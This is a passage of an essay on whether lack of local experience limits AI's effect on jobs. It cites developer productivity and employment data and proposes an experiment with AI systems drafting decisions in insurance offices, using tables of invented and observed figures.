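The essay argues that AI has compressed only the middle layer. It cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Releases would increase by about that much if writing code took a quarter of developers' time and became eight times as fast. In earlier studies, estimates of the share of time spent coding ranged from 9 to 61 percent.

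Employment has changed slowly too. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but they estimate that growth was about 3 percentage points a year lower than it would have been without AI. Their method leaves out the self-employed, so part of that gap may be engineers who started their own businesses.

Headlines about layoffs can mislead in the opposite direction. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, but some evidently cut jobs before they know what AI can do.

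These figures support the forecast of slow labour-market change, at least so far, but they don't explain it. AI as Normal Technology says that deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons other than a lack of capability. But it also says that both depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its environment, which sounds a lot like knowledge that comes from experience. It adds that when AI takes over one kind of decision, people move on to higher-level ones. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since the authors could interpret almost any advance in AI as moving people to higher-level decisions.

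The changes an accountable person makes can help show whether a firm needs her for accountability or because the AI lacks knowledge. If an engineer approves 999 of 1,000 programs unchanged, the firm mostly needs someone to take responsibility for them, whereas if she rewrites half, the system still lacks some ability or knowledge. The essay cites logs in which only 44 percent of the code written by agents ended up in what developers saved to their projects. That suggests missing ability or knowledge, but the developers had volunteered their logs, and they may have discarded some code because they were experimenting.

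New companies offer another comparison because they have no old departments to reorganise. In a 2026 interview, the political scientist Yascha Mounk and Narayanan discussed whether companies built around AI from the start could do without some of the human judgement that existing firms rely on. Mounk thought it plausible over a longer period, and Narayanan called the question a key point of disagreement with his critics. If such companies still need experienced people to correct their AI systems, slow reorganisation can't be the reason.

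AI companies are a similar case, because they have eager staff and cheap access to the best models. Narayanan told Cotra that his views would change substantially if he saw these companies trusting AI with broad responsibilities, such as leading teams or handling purchases. The companies' published figures on automated research show part of this, but only for work that is unusually easy to practise on a computer.

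Figures for the economy as a whole are harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. The consultancy McKinsey reported that month that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. More use without more profit could mean that agents are unreliable, that firms haven't reorganised, or that competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers.

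### A first day in an unfamiliar workplace

A better experiment would hold these other obstacles constant and vary only the system's experience. Researchers could recruit 20 insurance offices whose procedures have never been public and give an AI system a new employee's access to manuals, software and colleagues. The system would only draft decisions, and a person would approve each one, so errors would do little harm and every office would have the same rules about who was responsible. The researchers would pay for the computing.

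Experienced staff from other offices would grade the drafts, mixed with some by human beginners, without knowing who wrote them. The first day's results would show how well the system could do with general knowledge and a few questions. Researchers would then follow two copies of the system in each office for three months, one that kept what it learned and one that started afresh every morning. The difference in their performance would measure the value of local experience.

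A small gap might only mean that the system is bad at learning after release. To check this, the developer could retrain a third copy each week on the office's corrected drafts. If that copy improved and the one that kept notes did not, experience would be valuable but the system would lack a good way to use it.

Researchers would mainly compare generations of models. They would repeat the experiment with each new generation in new offices, since a later model might have read about the earlier offices. The table shows four patterns they might find, again with invented numbers. The halving time is how long local experience takes to cut the error rate in half.

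| Pattern | First-day errors, old and new model | Halving time, old and new model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 40%, 38% | 30 days, 28 days | The bottleneck remains |
| Better start | 40%, 10% | 30 days, 28 days | Records, simulation or transfer supply much of the knowledge |
| Faster learning | 40%, 38% | 30 days, 3 days | The new model needs much less experience |
| No improvement with practice | 40%, 38% | None, none | Something other than a lack of experience is holding the system back |

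An overall score might not show whether a model started out better or learned faster. After 30 days, the old model would make errors in 20 percent of cases, the model with the better start in about 5 percent, and the fast learner in close to none. Both new models would look like large improvements, but the fast learner would do more to remove the bottleneck, because it could presumably adapt to any new office within weeks.

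The experiment does not need to be enormous. Detecting a drop in errors from 30 to 20 percent would take about 290 independent drafts per copy, according to the formula used for drug trials. But drafts from the same office resemble each other. With 50 drafts from each office and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises to about 1,000 per copy, so 20 offices would be a sensible minimum. Comparing the copies within the same office would make the result more precise.

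The researchers should also use the same grading standard throughout. Cotra mentions Steve Newman's proposal to track the share of live GitHub problems that AI solves. As she notes, people would soon give AI every problem of the kinds it could handle, so the ones left would always be those it couldn't. Grading a fixed set of drafts in the same way each time avoids this.

The shop trials by Anthropic and Andon Labs came fairly close to this design, but the models, instructions and tools changed together, so nobody can tell how much the experience contributed. Three months in insurance offices would be too short to catch badly handled claims that end up in court years later, and offices that volunteer may be unusually well organised. The result would also be weak evidence about new drugs or untried policies.

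The last table brings together the main observations and what each view leads one to expect.

| Observation | If experience is a bottleneck | If it is not | Evidence by late 2026 | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning open-ended work after practice on games | Takes many real cases | Takes fewer with each generation | Some transfer to robots and real software | Undisclosed training data |
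| Capability built mostly in a laboratory | Works where rules or records are good | Also works in messy settings | Kapoor and colleagues' agent published an app | A single run of a well-documented process |
| General assistant that works out of the box | Becomes dependable one field at a time | Becomes dependable in many fields at once | Rabanser and colleagues found slow gains in reliability | Cost, security, disagreement about supervision |
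| Superhuman forecasting or persuasion | Possible after much practice | Possible with little practice | AI beat experts at some kinds of persuasion | Little or no cost to the person persuaded |
| Slow economic impact | Likely | Also likely | 22 percent of American firms use AI | Accountability, regulation, cost |
| First day in unfamiliar workplaces | Poor work, then slow improvement | Good work, or fast improvement | The shop trials come closest | Unusual volunteers, results that arrive late |

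These rows are not independent evidence. An agent that can't notice its own mistakes would do badly as an assistant, in an unfamiliar office and perhaps in a lawsuit, so one weakness could produce three results that all seem to confirm the bottleneck. If a later model overcame that weakness, all three results could change within months.
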